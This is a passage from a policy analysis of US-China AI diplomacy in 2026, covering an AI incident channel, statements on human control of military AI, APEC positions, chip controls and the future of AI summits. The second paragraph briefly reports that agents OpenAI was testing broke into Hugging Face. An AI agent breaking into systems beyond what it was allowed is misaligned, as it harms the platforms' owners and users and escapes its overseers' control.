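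Later that week Xi made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides had agreed on a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Their official statements differed on what to call the subject. The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had accepted the term. The Chinese government's statement, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

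In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If agents in an American test broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened and help both sides stop the agents. This would work only if Beijing believed the explanation, and each government would still decide which incidents to report.

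On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. That would go further than anything governments wrote about testing at the Paris or New Delhi summits.

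Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement's scope is unclear from his wording, because he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second.

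The Chinese account was more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. Neither account reports that the dialogue round promised for November took place. In 2024 Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer than the 2024 statement.

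On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The administration was willing to state a principle to one rival but not to start negotiating a binding rule with 127 other parties to the weapons convention.

### What each government wants

Trump told the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). He also promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle it (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios also rejected global governance of AI. Washington will use large meetings to promote American technology, but it prefers to discuss dangers in a small setting where other countries can't outvote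 it. Even there it wants to keep its lead, which Bessent called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

At the same summit, Xi said that APEC members were "like passengers riding the same boat" and urged them to keep technology open. IANS reports that he called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and offered 20 million dollars for APEC cooperation. Chinese officials also want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Broad forums suit China because most of their members are developing countries that want cheaper access to AI, and China can offer them models to download. American chip controls are also unpopular in those countries.

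China's support for broad forums also has limits. It has not endorsed a REAIM text on military AI since 2023, and the organization it is founding will give it more influence than it has at the UN.

The two governments agree more about AI than about the choice of forum. Both want rapid growth and say that humans should stay in control, but they disagree about who should write the rules and who may buy the chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who saw the new restrictions as a threat to the fragile improvement in relations.

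### Whether an AI summit can stay united

The United States and China favor different forums, but both signed the New Delhi declaration, which did not force them to choose between those forums. The Paris statement, which the United States did not sign, had backed the UN dialogue.

This gives Switzerland a problem in June 2027. It has linked its summit to the UN dialogue, whose second session will have ended only weeks earlier. The United States might not sign a Geneva declaration that praises the UN, but leaving the UN out could disappoint China and many developing countries. Switzerland could omit the UN's role from the declaration and describe the UN's work in a chair's summary.

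Disagreements over technical standards would be harder to resolve with careful wording. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If agents built to one standard could not work with services built to the other, companies and governments would have to choose between the two, as in the line model with two rival forums. Some participants feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organization would divide the discussion of AI into two camps. A summit held after such a split could still produce a unanimous declaration, but only by avoiding standards.

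The United States and China may be more likely to neglect the AI summits than to clash openly over them. Trump and Xi have dealt with AI in person, with the Treasury secretary handling preparations, while Washington sent advisers to New Delhi and to the UN dialogue. If this continues, both countries may keep signing summit texts because the texts matter little to them.

### What a deal between two powers would leave for the rest

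There is a strong case that a serious agreement between Washington and Beijing would make the summits redundant. According to the UN panel, the two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. In Barrett's model, two countries can sustain a costly agreement more easily than a large group can. Test results and warnings about security flaws are also easier to share with one other government than with 88. Leaders have little time, and Washington already treats even the G20 as an occasion for the two presidents to meet.

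But two major powers have sometimes settled enough between themselves for a larger forum to finish the work. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a nuclear nonproliferation treaty to a committee of eighteen nations. Other governments secured changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and nearly every country eventually joined. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi announced national climate targets together, a year before governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

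Nuclear and climate deals between major powers also needed other countries, because those countries could build bombs or burn coal. Whether an AI deal between the United States and China needs them depends on what it covers. The two governments can run an incident channel without a summit's approval. A limit on training dangerous models would need other countries, because developers could move to any that had enough chips and electricity. The American attempt to control chips in foreign data centers shows that such places already matter. The more a deal restricted developers, the more other governments would have to apply the same rules, and a summit could be a good place to ask them.

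The agreements reached so far contain too little to replace the summits or give them much to extend. One modest step would be to agree on a definition of a serious AI incident, which other governments could use in their own alerts. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed sharing information on incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions, so negotiators in Geneva would have earlier work to build on. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on such specific problems.

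Talks between two governments can also lapse easily, as they did after a single meeting under the Biden administration. The current dialogue began within the trade consultations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Trump and Xi still have to settle the future of their tariff truce, probably when they meet in Miami in mid-December.
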